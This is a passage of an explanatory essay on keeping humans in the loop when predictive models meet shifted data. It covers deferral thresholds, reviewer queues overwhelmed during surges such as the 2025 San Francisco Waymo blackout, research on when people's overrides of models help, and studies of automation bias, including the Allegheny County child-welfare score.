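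Two models each went through 27 tests, covering nine kinds of shifted data with three training runs each. A risk score that combined several signs of uncertainty exceeded the 10% target in five tests on the smaller model and three on the larger. The model's highest stated probability, the obvious score to use, exceeded it in 15 tests on the smaller model and five on the larger. However, with the combined score, the smaller model answered only 38% of the shifted questions and the larger 56%, and they would have left the rest to people.

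With a target of 5% and a threshold certified only on familiar data, the smaller model answered no shifted questions and the larger one answered 1.4% of them. Neither exceeded the target in any test, but this means little because they answered so few questions.

In one test the team removed the correct option from the list, leaving only wrong answers. With the full method and a 10% target, the models still answered about 60% of these questions. The lender faced a similar situation after the layoffs, when neither of its model's two risk estimates was right for salaried applicants. The language models in the test had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to those systems.

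In another design, the person and the model work on every case together. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), a person first lists the plausible answers, such as possible diagnoses, and the model then removes unlikely ones and adds any the person may have missed. The simpler of the two versions again requires exchangeable data, an assumption Noorani and colleagues call fragile in practice, partly because people change what they list once they learn what the model is good at. The second version adjusts its thresholds after each case, much like adaptive conformal inference, and label delay limits it in the same way.

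### When too many cases arrive at once

Better signals of doubt can send reviewers more cases than they can handle. If the lender's model correctly estimated the 14% risk after the layoffs, it would refer 800 applications a month to underwriters who had previously received none. Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, which holds only while a reviewer is free.

Suppose three reviewers can each clear a case a minute, or 180 an hour together, and normally receive 60 an hour. They are busy a third of the time. If the requests have unrelated causes, the number per hour will usually stay between about 45 and 75 and will practically never reach 180 by chance. A manager looking at these records could reasonably conclude that three reviewers are more than enough.

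A shock gives many cases the same reason to need help at the same moment. If requests rise to 600 an hour, the queue grows by 420 an hour (600 − 180). After two hours, 840 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait

840 / 180 ≈ 4.7 hours.

If requests then fall back to 60 an hour, the queue shrinks by only 120 cases an hour and takes another seven hours to clear. Doubling the reviewers' speed would not have prevented the backlog, since 360 an hour is still less than 600.

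Chow's rule should include the cost of waiting. If each hour of delay costs a quarter as much as the review itself, a wait of 4.7 hours raises the lender's ratio from 8% to about 17%. Cases with an error probability between those values should go to a person on an ordinary day but not during the surge. The organisation could also send reviewers only the 180 most doubtful cases an hour. That works only if the model can still rank cases by how likely it is to be wrong, and Doku's results suggest that this ability weakens when it is most needed. Learning to defer adds another risk, because a model trained to leave certain cases to people may do worst on those cases, and during a surge there may be nobody free to take them.

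The consequences of waiting also matter. A loan application can sit in a file for five hours with little harm, but a car cannot sit in a junction that long.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The employee gives advice but doesn't drive the car.

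Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage. It attributed the stalled cars to a backlog caused by a spike in confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. Some signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal. Cars waiting for an answer stayed at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back. In the invented queue, a 55-minute surge would leave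 385 cases waiting and a delay of more than two hours.

The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. According to the filing, cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes when they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total doesn't measure how many cars were waiting for an answer at a dark signal.

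The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026. SFCTA mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Its count of at least 63 retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

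The blackout resembled a covariate shift. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals, and they crossed thousands of them, but the blackout changed how many cars met one at the same time. The driving software mostly worked, but the process for handing doubtful cases to people did not. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

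### What the critics add

Waymo disclosed at the March hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). Its fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles in December (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*), so each person covered roughly 36 cars. That may be ample on a normal day, but Waymo's account of the 20 December blackout omits how many requests came in and how long each one took, so it is unclear whether that staffing could have been enough then.

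More staff might not have been enough. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage would by itself. Some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that can't move because another is in front of it.

Smith also says that a car waiting for a person's response needs less from that person if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe place to stop than if it pauses in a live traffic lane. He argues that a car that pauses there may not qualify as level 4, the industry's term for automation that does not rely on a person to take over.

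Accounts of the cause also differ. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed, and experts had told Axios soon after the blackout that they suspected something similar. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention a lost connection. Both could have happened. Extra staff can shorten a queue of requests, but cars that lose their connection need a different fix.

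Tesla (2026), a competitor, told the CPUC that its own vehicles had completed every ride that day. Those vehicles have driver-assistance software and a human driver. They show the advantage of having a person in every car, which is the expense that robotaxis are meant to remove.

Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that its rulemaking needed to address, but California still tightened its rules. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted standards for the qualifications and training of remote staff (Land Line, *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*). A bill, SB 1246, proposed limiting how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor (CBS News, *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*). It has since become law, and it requires stronger operator support from 2028 and allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs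 emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

### Letting the cars decide more for themselves

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request human help. Staff can now mark a region as having a power outage, which gives every car there the reason the signals are dark and lets it cross "more decisively", in the company's words. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so managers can act sooner.

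Marking a region has an advantage over hiring more reviewers, because one person's decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. In the invented queue, marking would have to eliminate at least 70% of the 600 requests an hour to bring them within the reviewers' capacity of 180. If it eliminated only half, the queue would still grow by 120 an hour. The drawback is that the cars all rely on the same mark, so if someone marks the wrong area or forgets to remove the mark, every car there acts on the same error.

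"More decisively" could describe two changes, which Chow's rule helps to separate. A car with information about the blackout may be less likely to misjudge the junction, and so have less reason to request a check. If Waymo instead only raised the threshold for requesting one, the cars would hold up traffic less but make more of the mistakes that the checks used to catch. That could still be worthwhile during a surge in requests, when answers take so long that waiting is dangerous.

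The value of the remedy depends on how often a remote employee's answer changed what the car was about to do. If staff nearly always replied that the car could go, the checks prevented few mistakes. The share of stops that ended with the car driving on, 96%, doesn't measure this, since some of those cars may have moved only because someone helped them. Waymo notes that without an expert reviewing each stop, it isn't always possible to tell whether the help was necessary.

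Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, goes further than the company. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection, that regulators had made them dependent on one, and that less human intervention would make them safer. Pulling over is a good fallback for a car that has lost contact, but that doesn't mean the car should also cross more junctions unaided.

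ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. One car with passengers drove over a lit firework. The signals had not failed, so marking a blackout would not have helped. The mayor then asked the state for standards that cover major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

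In November, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Neither report connects the incidents with the blackout update. But a higher threshold for asking a person would make cars more likely to drive into construction zones, which is the opposite mistake to waiting at a dark signal.

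## When a person should override a model

After the layoffs, the hypothetical lender's model still predicts a 4% risk of default for every salaried applicant, so it refers none of them to an underwriter. Someone has to notice that the model is wrong and step in unprompted. This helps the lender only if that person predicts defaults better than the model does, and field studies of overrides have found both gains and losses.

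### Four kinds of override

A person can *overrule the model in a single case*, as when an underwriter refuses an applicant whom the model approved. They can also *adjust a single output* and leave the decision to the usual rule. Suppose a lender approves loans only when the predicted risk is below 10%. If an underwriter raises one applicant's predicted risk from 4% to 9%, the lender still approves the loan, but if the underwriter raises it to 12%, the lender refuses.

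Companies routinely let people override or adjust a model's output. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms set the prices of most products at Zalando, a large European online retailer, while managers monitor those prices and can override them. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov explain that demand forecasters adjust their software's figures to allow for events that might suddenly change demand, such as a competitor's actions.

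An *overlay* is a standing adjustment to many outputs at once, like the ones that Zillow, an American property company, applied to its model's house prices. If the lender's managers added 5 percentage points to the predicted risk of every salaried applicant, the lender would still approve all 800 a month, but if they added 10, it would refuse them all. A model with more inputs would give more varied predictions, so the lender would refuse more applicants gradually as the overlay grew. Finally, a person can *stop the system* and switch to a fallback. The lender might have underwriters decide every application, or make no loans.

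An underwriter needs to know something about one applicant to overrule or adjust a case. An overlay or a stop requires a belief about many applicants, for instance that salaried borrowers have become riskier. It can correct or spoil 800 decisions, depending on whether that belief is right.

### A test for single cases

Overriding a model on individual cases helps only if the person is right more often than the model on the cases they override. Someone who would be less accurate than the model overall can still improve the results by overriding only the few cases where they know better. When the decision is yes or no, an override reverses it, so either the person or the model is right. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally harmful, more than half of the overrides must be correct for overriding to help.

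A default loses the lender nine times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender has to count money rather than the number of mistakes. Suppose an underwriter overrules 50 of the model's 800 monthly approvals in ordinary times. If 6 of those 50 applicants would have defaulted, the lender avoids losses of 54 and gives up profits of 44, counting the profit on one repaid loan as 1. It gains 10, although the underwriter was wrong about 44 people. If only 4 would have defaulted, the lender avoids losses of 36 and gives up profits of 46. It loses 10, even though the people the underwriter turned down were twice as risky as the average salaried applicant.

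After the layoffs, the underwriter could pick the 50 approvals to override at random. On average, 7 of those loans would have defaulted, so the lender would avoid 63 in losses and give up 43 in profit, a net gain of 20. When the model is wrong about a whole group, the underwriter doesn't need skill to choose which approvals to override. But 50 overrides recover only 20 of the 320 that the lender now loses each month, so the lender needs an overlay or a stop.

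To check whether its underwriters pass this test, the lender would have to approve a random sample of the applicants they wanted to refuse.

### The broken-leg argument

A well-known argument for overrides comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who was mostly a critic of expert judgement. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mainly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the psychologists had, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

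Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. In a *broken-leg case*, a person knows a decisive fact that the model does not use. A sudden shock can look like a broken-leg case that affects every customer at once, but the argument for overriding the model then depends on four premises:

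1. The person knows a fact that the model lacks.
2. The fact is decisive.
3. The person can tell such facts from false ones.
4. The person judges the new situation better than the model does.

People often have information that a model lacks. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied a child-protection agency in Colorado whose risk model relies on a family's history with the agency but does not use the allegation in the latest call, which the social workers hear in full. In other organisations, the model may already use what the person knows. If the lender's model used an applicant's industry, an underwriter who added a few points of risk because the industry was unstable would be counting the same fact twice.

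A new fact also has to be strong enough to change the decision. The odds of default for a salaried applicant are 1 to 24, and the lender should refuse a loan only if they exceed 1 to 9, a risk of 10%. By Bayes' rule, a fact justifies a refusal only if it is more than 24/9 ≈ 2.7 times as common among defaulters as among repayers. If a recent change of address were twice as common among defaulters, it would raise the risk to 7.7%, and the lender should still approve the loan. Few facts about a borrower are decisive on their own, whereas the law required workers in the Colorado agency to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history with the agency.

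People also find decisive facts where there are none. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, observed companies' sales forecast review meetings and note that people readily explain every swing in a graph, including the random ones. They repeat the writer Nassim Taleb's story of a day in December 2003, after the capture of Saddam Hussein, when the price of US government bonds rose and then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture.

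A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the fact is real. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt no less sure of them. He called this the *illusion of validity*.

Even someone who correctly sees that conditions have changed may not know how to respond. Klein and Kahneman, who had long studied experts' successes and errors respectively, jointly concluded that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. The fire commanders in Klein's research had learned from more than ten years of real and simulated fires. At a fire, they usually thought of one plausible plan, checked it mentally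 and carried it out.

An underwriter has much less chance to learn. Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that expertise requires immediate and accurate feedback, but an underwriter may wait a year to find out whether a borrower repays. According to the textbook chapter *Expertise*, the relationship between cues and outcomes must also be stable, and a concept shift changes that relationship. A shock without precedent therefore leaves the expert without relevant experience and the model without relevant data.

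A person may have experienced a kind of shock that is missing from the model's training data. A lender's records may go back only six years, while an older underwriter remembers an earlier recession, although nobody learns very much from a single recession. People can also sometimes predict a shock's effects from ordinary knowledge of cause and effect. They can infer that a professor with a broken leg is unlikely to go out that evening without studying similar cases. In the same way, managers who hear of mass layoffs can infer that more salaried borrowers will default, but they probably can't say whether the default rate will rise to 8% or to 14%. The right decision depends on that number, because the lender should carry on lending at 8% and stop at 14%.

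People also apply their knowledge inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test results. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it gave the same result the same weight every time. This is a reason to prefer an overlay to hundreds of separate overrides when a shock affects everyone, because an overlay applies one judgement uniformly. However, it also applies any error in that judgement uniformly.

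### How often a perceived shock is real

A person who stops a model because of a shock is acting on a belief about a rare event. Suppose that a shock hits in 1% of weeks, that an operator recognises 80% of shocks, and that the same operator wrongly sees a shock in 5% of calm weeks. In 10,000 weeks, the average result would be:

| | Operator sees a shock | Operator sees none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
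| Shock | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Calm | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The operator sees a shock in 575 weeks and is right in 80 of them, or 14%. Most of the perceived shocks are false because calm weeks outnumber shock weeks 99 to 1. Meehl criticised clinicians for ignoring such base rates, among other errors.

A false alarm may still be worth the price. Let G be the amount that stopping the model saves in a week with a shock, and let C be the amount that stopping it costs in a calm week. Stopping whenever the operator sees a shock pays only if

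80G > 495C,

so G must be more than about 6.2 times C. A trading firm whose model earns 1 in a calm week and loses 20 in a shock should stop trading on this evidence, even though it will be wrong about six times out of seven. The lender should not. Refusing everyone saves it 320 a month after the layoffs but costs 480 in an ordinary month, so G is only two-thirds of C. It would have to be more than 60% sure of the shock before stopping made sense.

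Avoiding false alarms improves these odds much more than recognising more shocks does. If the operator recognised every shock, the chance that a perceived shock was real would rise only from 14% to 17%. If the operator instead wrongly saw a shock in 1% of calm weeks, that chance would rise to 45%, and stopping would be worthwhile once G exceeded 1.24 times C.

A second opinion has a similar effect. If two operators with the original error rates judged independently and the lender stopped only when both saw a shock, it would make 64 correct stops and about 25 false ones. That would be good enough for the lender, although it would miss 36 of the 100 shocks instead of 20. In practice, the two operators would probably read the same news and make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

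Operators would also find it hard to learn their own error rates. Someone who watched the model for 20 years would see about ten shocks, far less practice than a fire commander gets.

The calculation assumes that the lender can only stop or do nothing. Suppose its staff can phone employers and establish within a month whether mass layoffs have happened. If the lender stops lending during that month, a false alarm costs it 480. If the alarm is real, the lender stays out of the market until a corrected model is ready and avoids losing 4,800 over the fifteen months. The avoided loss is now 10 times the cost of a false alarm, so stopping is better than doing nothing. But the lender would do better still to keep lending while the staff make their calls. Lending for that month has a 14% chance of losing 320, while stopping has an 86% chance of needlessly giving up 480. Stopping first and checking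 afterwards makes more sense when another hour of operation could kill someone.

The base rate relevant to overriding a model is that of shocks that make its decisions wrong, which is lower than the base rate of all shocks. Some shocks are so obvious that the base rate hardly matters for recognizing them. If a sign such as a national lockdown appears in 80% of shocks but in only one calm week out of 10,000, it correctly indicates a shock about 99% of the time. But an obvious shock doesn't always harm the model. The hospital models that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues followed went through the pandemic without a significant loss of net benefit, so switching them off in 2020 would probably have been a mistake.

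### What happens when forecasters adjust their software

Forecasts of product demand allow an unusually direct test of overrides, because researchers can compare both the software's forecast and the adjusted one with later sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

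The 2007 article by Fildes and Goodwin, apparently based on the same data, reports that forecasters adjusted 75% of the forecasts. In the three companies where the adjustments helped, they reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward adjustments in these companies went in the wrong direction, as when a forecaster raises a figure from 600 to 650 and the company then sells 580. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

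Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments do well because making them takes nerve, so forecasters wait until they have reliable information about an important event. These adjustments resemble broken-leg cases. Forecasters seemed to make many of the small ones mainly to show that they were still doing their job. Fildes and Goodwin blame the poor record of upward adjustments on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

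In the spring of 2020, a ban on upward adjustments would have prevented a seller of hand sanitizer from raising its forecast just as demand was rising sharply, although such a ban looks good in hindsight and in ordinary conditions. Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend a ban either, and advise companies to make upward adjustments more carefully and with better market information.

The fourth company, a retailer, looked much worse. Its forecasters' upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. However, many of these adjustments were meant to estimate how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than the most likely sales. The forecasters might raise a forecast of 500 to 550 even if 500 was their best guess. Such an adjustment counts as an error when measured against actual sales, though 550 might have been a sensible amount to stock. The retailer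 had never worked out whether its adjustments led to too much stock or too little, so nobody could say whether they helped.

Forecasters at one company never fitted their statistical methods to data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different." Fildes and Goodwin found no evidence that they had tested whether the trends had changed. Discarding older data leaves the model less able to find real patterns, so its forecasts may need more correction by hand.

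Later evidence casts doubt on how often forecasters have useful private knowledge. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of the products. Large downward adjustments usually helped, as before. But the paper found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

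One possible cue is a large error in the previous forecast, which Fildes and Goodwin mention in a conference abstract on the same research. Such an error is a real warning after a sudden shift, but in ordinary times it is often due to chance. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets also found that a statistical correction for bias improved the adjusted forecasts, so a company can let people adjust the software's forecast and then apply a correction of this kind.

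### What happens when merchants override stock decisions

A more accurate forecast doesn't always earn a company more money, so two field experiments at retailers of car and spare parts measured profit directly. In the first, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. The merchants may have helped with growing products because the tool presumably had shorter sales records for them.

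The second experiment had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. The experiment also confirmed that better forecasts do not necessarily lead to higher profits.

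Growing products are unlikely to explain the difference, because they made up only 521 of the 17,476 products in the second experiment, according to the appendix by Kesavan and colleagues. If all products had contributed equally to profit and only the growing ones had gained, they would have needed a gain of about 165% to produce the average gain. Established products probably gained as well.

The kind of override may matter more. In the second experiment, merchants supplied a forecast and the algorithm still turned it into a stock decision, so people could contribute what they knew about demand while the software handled the trade-off between too much stock and too little. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments did not compare the two methods, and their tools and products may have differed in other ways.

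### A randomised trial in child protection

The trial by Grimon and Mills tested whether a model helps people who are free to ignore it. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers decided which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the predicted risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The team had no score for the other households. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams investigated about 30% of the reports.

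The main outcome, an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions with injuries fell by 21%, although the evidence for this result was weaker (p = 0.068). Hospital records are a good measure here because they cover children whom the teams decided not to investigate.

The teams investigated high-scoring children about as often with the score as without it, but with the score they chose better which of these children to investigate. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered how much a new investigation would help, whereas the model predicted only the level of risk. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those in which the team's notes contained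 words like "unclear" or "unknown". In the other cases, the estimated effect was close to zero.

The closest thing to a test of overrides comes from children who received the top score but whom the teams left without an investigation. The harm index of these children was later almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had not seen the score, and about 0.1 above when they had, although the difference rests on limited data (p = 0.07). Teams that saw the score were apparently better at recognising which high-risk children could safely go without an investigation.

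In the trial, people did better with the model than without it. The trial couldn't directly test whether they also did better than the model alone would have done, because the law ruled out a group in which the model made the decisions. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group by assuming that the agency would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. For children whom the workers investigated but the model would have passed over, the simulation assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the model. For children whom only the model would have investigated, Grimon and Mills tried a range of possible benefits.

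With realistic benefits, people who had the score did slightly better than this best case for the model, but the difference was within the margin of error. Because the simulation favored the model so heavily, it is plausible that people and the model together would beat automation, but this is much less certain than the finding that the score helped the workers.

### Which studies observed a shock

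Of these studies, only the child-protection trial clearly took place during a shock, and it does not measure how well overrides work in one. It began in the first year of the pandemic, but by then reports to the agency had returned to at least 80% of their usual level, and schools were teaching in person again at least part of the time. Families with and without a score faced the same conditions, so the trial cannot show whether the workers' judgement was more useful than usual. The workers were also adding their judgement to a model that still worked. Its training data came from 2010–2014, but higher scores were still associated with more harm to children during the trial.

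The forecasting and retail studies measure everyday overrides by size, direction and type of product. Fildes and Goodwin published their figures in 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, and the first merchant experiment appeared in 2020, probably too early to include the pandemic. The studies test only changes to single decisions, forecasts or inputs, not overlays or decisions to stop a whole system.

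These results may understate the value of overrides after a shock. When a model works well, a person has few mistakes to correct, whereas after the layoffs even random refusals would save the lender money. But the forecasters often moved the forecast in the wrong direction even when adjusting for promotions and price changes, which they had seen many times, and they would have had much less practice with a shock. An override can also correct only a failure that someone has noticed, and the studies of forecasters and merchants leave out the failures that nobody noticed.

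## Whether operators notice that a model has failed

In the first year after the layoffs, the hypothetical lender's underwriters see little cause for worry on their screens, because the defaults still come from earlier loans. To suspect the model, an underwriter needs other evidence, such as a newspaper report or a payslip from a factory that is about to close. Long before machine learning, psychologists studied how well people use such evidence and found that they make two opposite kinds of error.

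### Trusting too much, then too little

*Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an *error of omission*, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an underwriter never opens the file of an approved applicant whose employer has just announced its closure. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation and disregards information that contradicts it. For example, an underwriter refuses a salaried applicant whom a faulty data feed lists as self-employed, even though her payslips are on the desk.

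*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than human judgement. In the experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, some people preferred human judgement even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. They relied on the algorithm less after seeing it repeat the same mistake, but having some control over its output raised their reliance again.

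Researchers have mostly studied the two biases in different settings. Much of the work on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as a pilot judging the state of an aircraft, which could in principle be checked. Work on aversion mostly concerns forecasts of sales or of people's behaviour, where even the best model is often wrong. A lender has reason to expect both biases, because a loan decision depends on a forecast of whether the borrower will repay, and noticing that the model has stopped working is a diagnosis.

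The lender may well see both biases, one after the other. For twelve months, every outcome that arrives seems to confirm the model, which encourages the underwriters to override too little. Defaults then jump from 32 to 112 a month. The lender installs a corrected model in month 15, but loans that the old model approved keep defaulting at that rate until month 27. Underwriters who judged the new model by the latest defaults would therefore trust it least during a year when it was making the right decisions. This sequence is an inference from separate findings about the two biases, and the experiments described below are too short to test it.

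### Why people watch a reliable system badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave a person to watch the result. Earlier research on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also lose their skills through lack of use, yet they usually have to take over when conditions are abnormal and the job is hardest.

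Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias.

Some of this inattention is reasonable. In ordinary times, reviewing a salaried applicant costs the lender more than it saves, so no manager looking at the accounts would object to an underwriter who skims the approved files. After the layoffs, reviews could save more than they cost, but by then skimming is a habit that has produced good results for years.

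Showing operators how the model's decisions turned out would be the obvious remedy. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin and colleagues found in large randomised experiments that laypeople's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy on held-out data and the accuracy they observed. For a year after the layoffs, the lender's underwriters have only the stated accuracy, which was measured under the old conditions.

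*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that when people can't see a model's results, they judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This works tolerably well when their confidence is well founded. But an experienced underwriter may be most confident that borrowers with steady salaries are safe. The model agrees because it learned from the same years as the underwriter, and each agreement makes the underwriter trust it more. When layoffs make those borrowers risky, the underwriter and the model both misjudge them.

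### The fault in Allegheny County

The best field evidence on whether professionals correct a faulty model comes from the Allegheny County child-welfare score mentioned earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the fault because the county was open about it. Workers on the county's hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to *screen in*, meaning that a social worker will investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of items of administrative data about the people involved.

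Two models produce the score. One predicts whether the authorities will place the child outside the home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the report carries a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

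The fault was in the live data, where some database queries returned zeros instead of the true, higher values. Other inputs differed from later records for more ordinary reasons, such as a change in who was identified as the perpetrator as the case developed. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the score on the worker's screen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out reports that the law required workers to investigate and reports already tied to an open investigation, because the worker had no choice to make.

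The workers clearly used the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose recalculated placement score was at least 18, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%. They also overrode the tool. They screened in only 66% of the reports labeled mandatory, so in about a third of these cases a worker wanted to screen the report out and a supervisor agreed.

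The workers also followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They screened in 57% of the reports that were labeled by mistake. The 66% includes these reports, so the rate for correctly labeled ones must have been higher. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

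Social workers' findings on their visits support these choices. After investigating reports in the same 11-to-15 range, they accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers who screened reports were less good at catching scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they screened in overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. They avoided many errors of omission but fewer errors of commission, and more than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory label were still investigated.

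These results do not show that anyone noticed the tool was broken. Suppose a worker forms her own impression of each family on the 20-point scale, then acts on the average of that impression and the displayed score. The tool displays 13 for two families, which is correct for the first, but the second should have scored 18. If her impressions are accurate, the averages are 13 and 15.5, so she is more likely to screen in the second family, even without suspecting a fault. She needs only some independent information and the habit of giving it weight.

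For the highest-risk families, the workers seem to have relied almost entirely on other information. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that reports that should have carried the mandatory label had about the same chance of an investigation whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced, because if the displayed score made no difference to these reports, introducing it should not have changed how workers handled them. Perhaps the workers learned from the tool which family histories to take seriously, or perhaps too few of these reports had very low scores for a real difference to be detectable.

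The conditions were also unusually favourable. Most of the errors were mild. Workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history when the score was wrong. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well.

The Allegheny County case differs most from a shock in that the families had not changed. The input data were faulty, and scores were judged wrong by comparison with the same model's scores on correct inputs. After mass layoffs, the lender's model would be wrong even with correct inputs, and an underwriter who checked the full file would find an applicant who resembled the good borrowers of earlier years.

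### People facing unfamiliar cases

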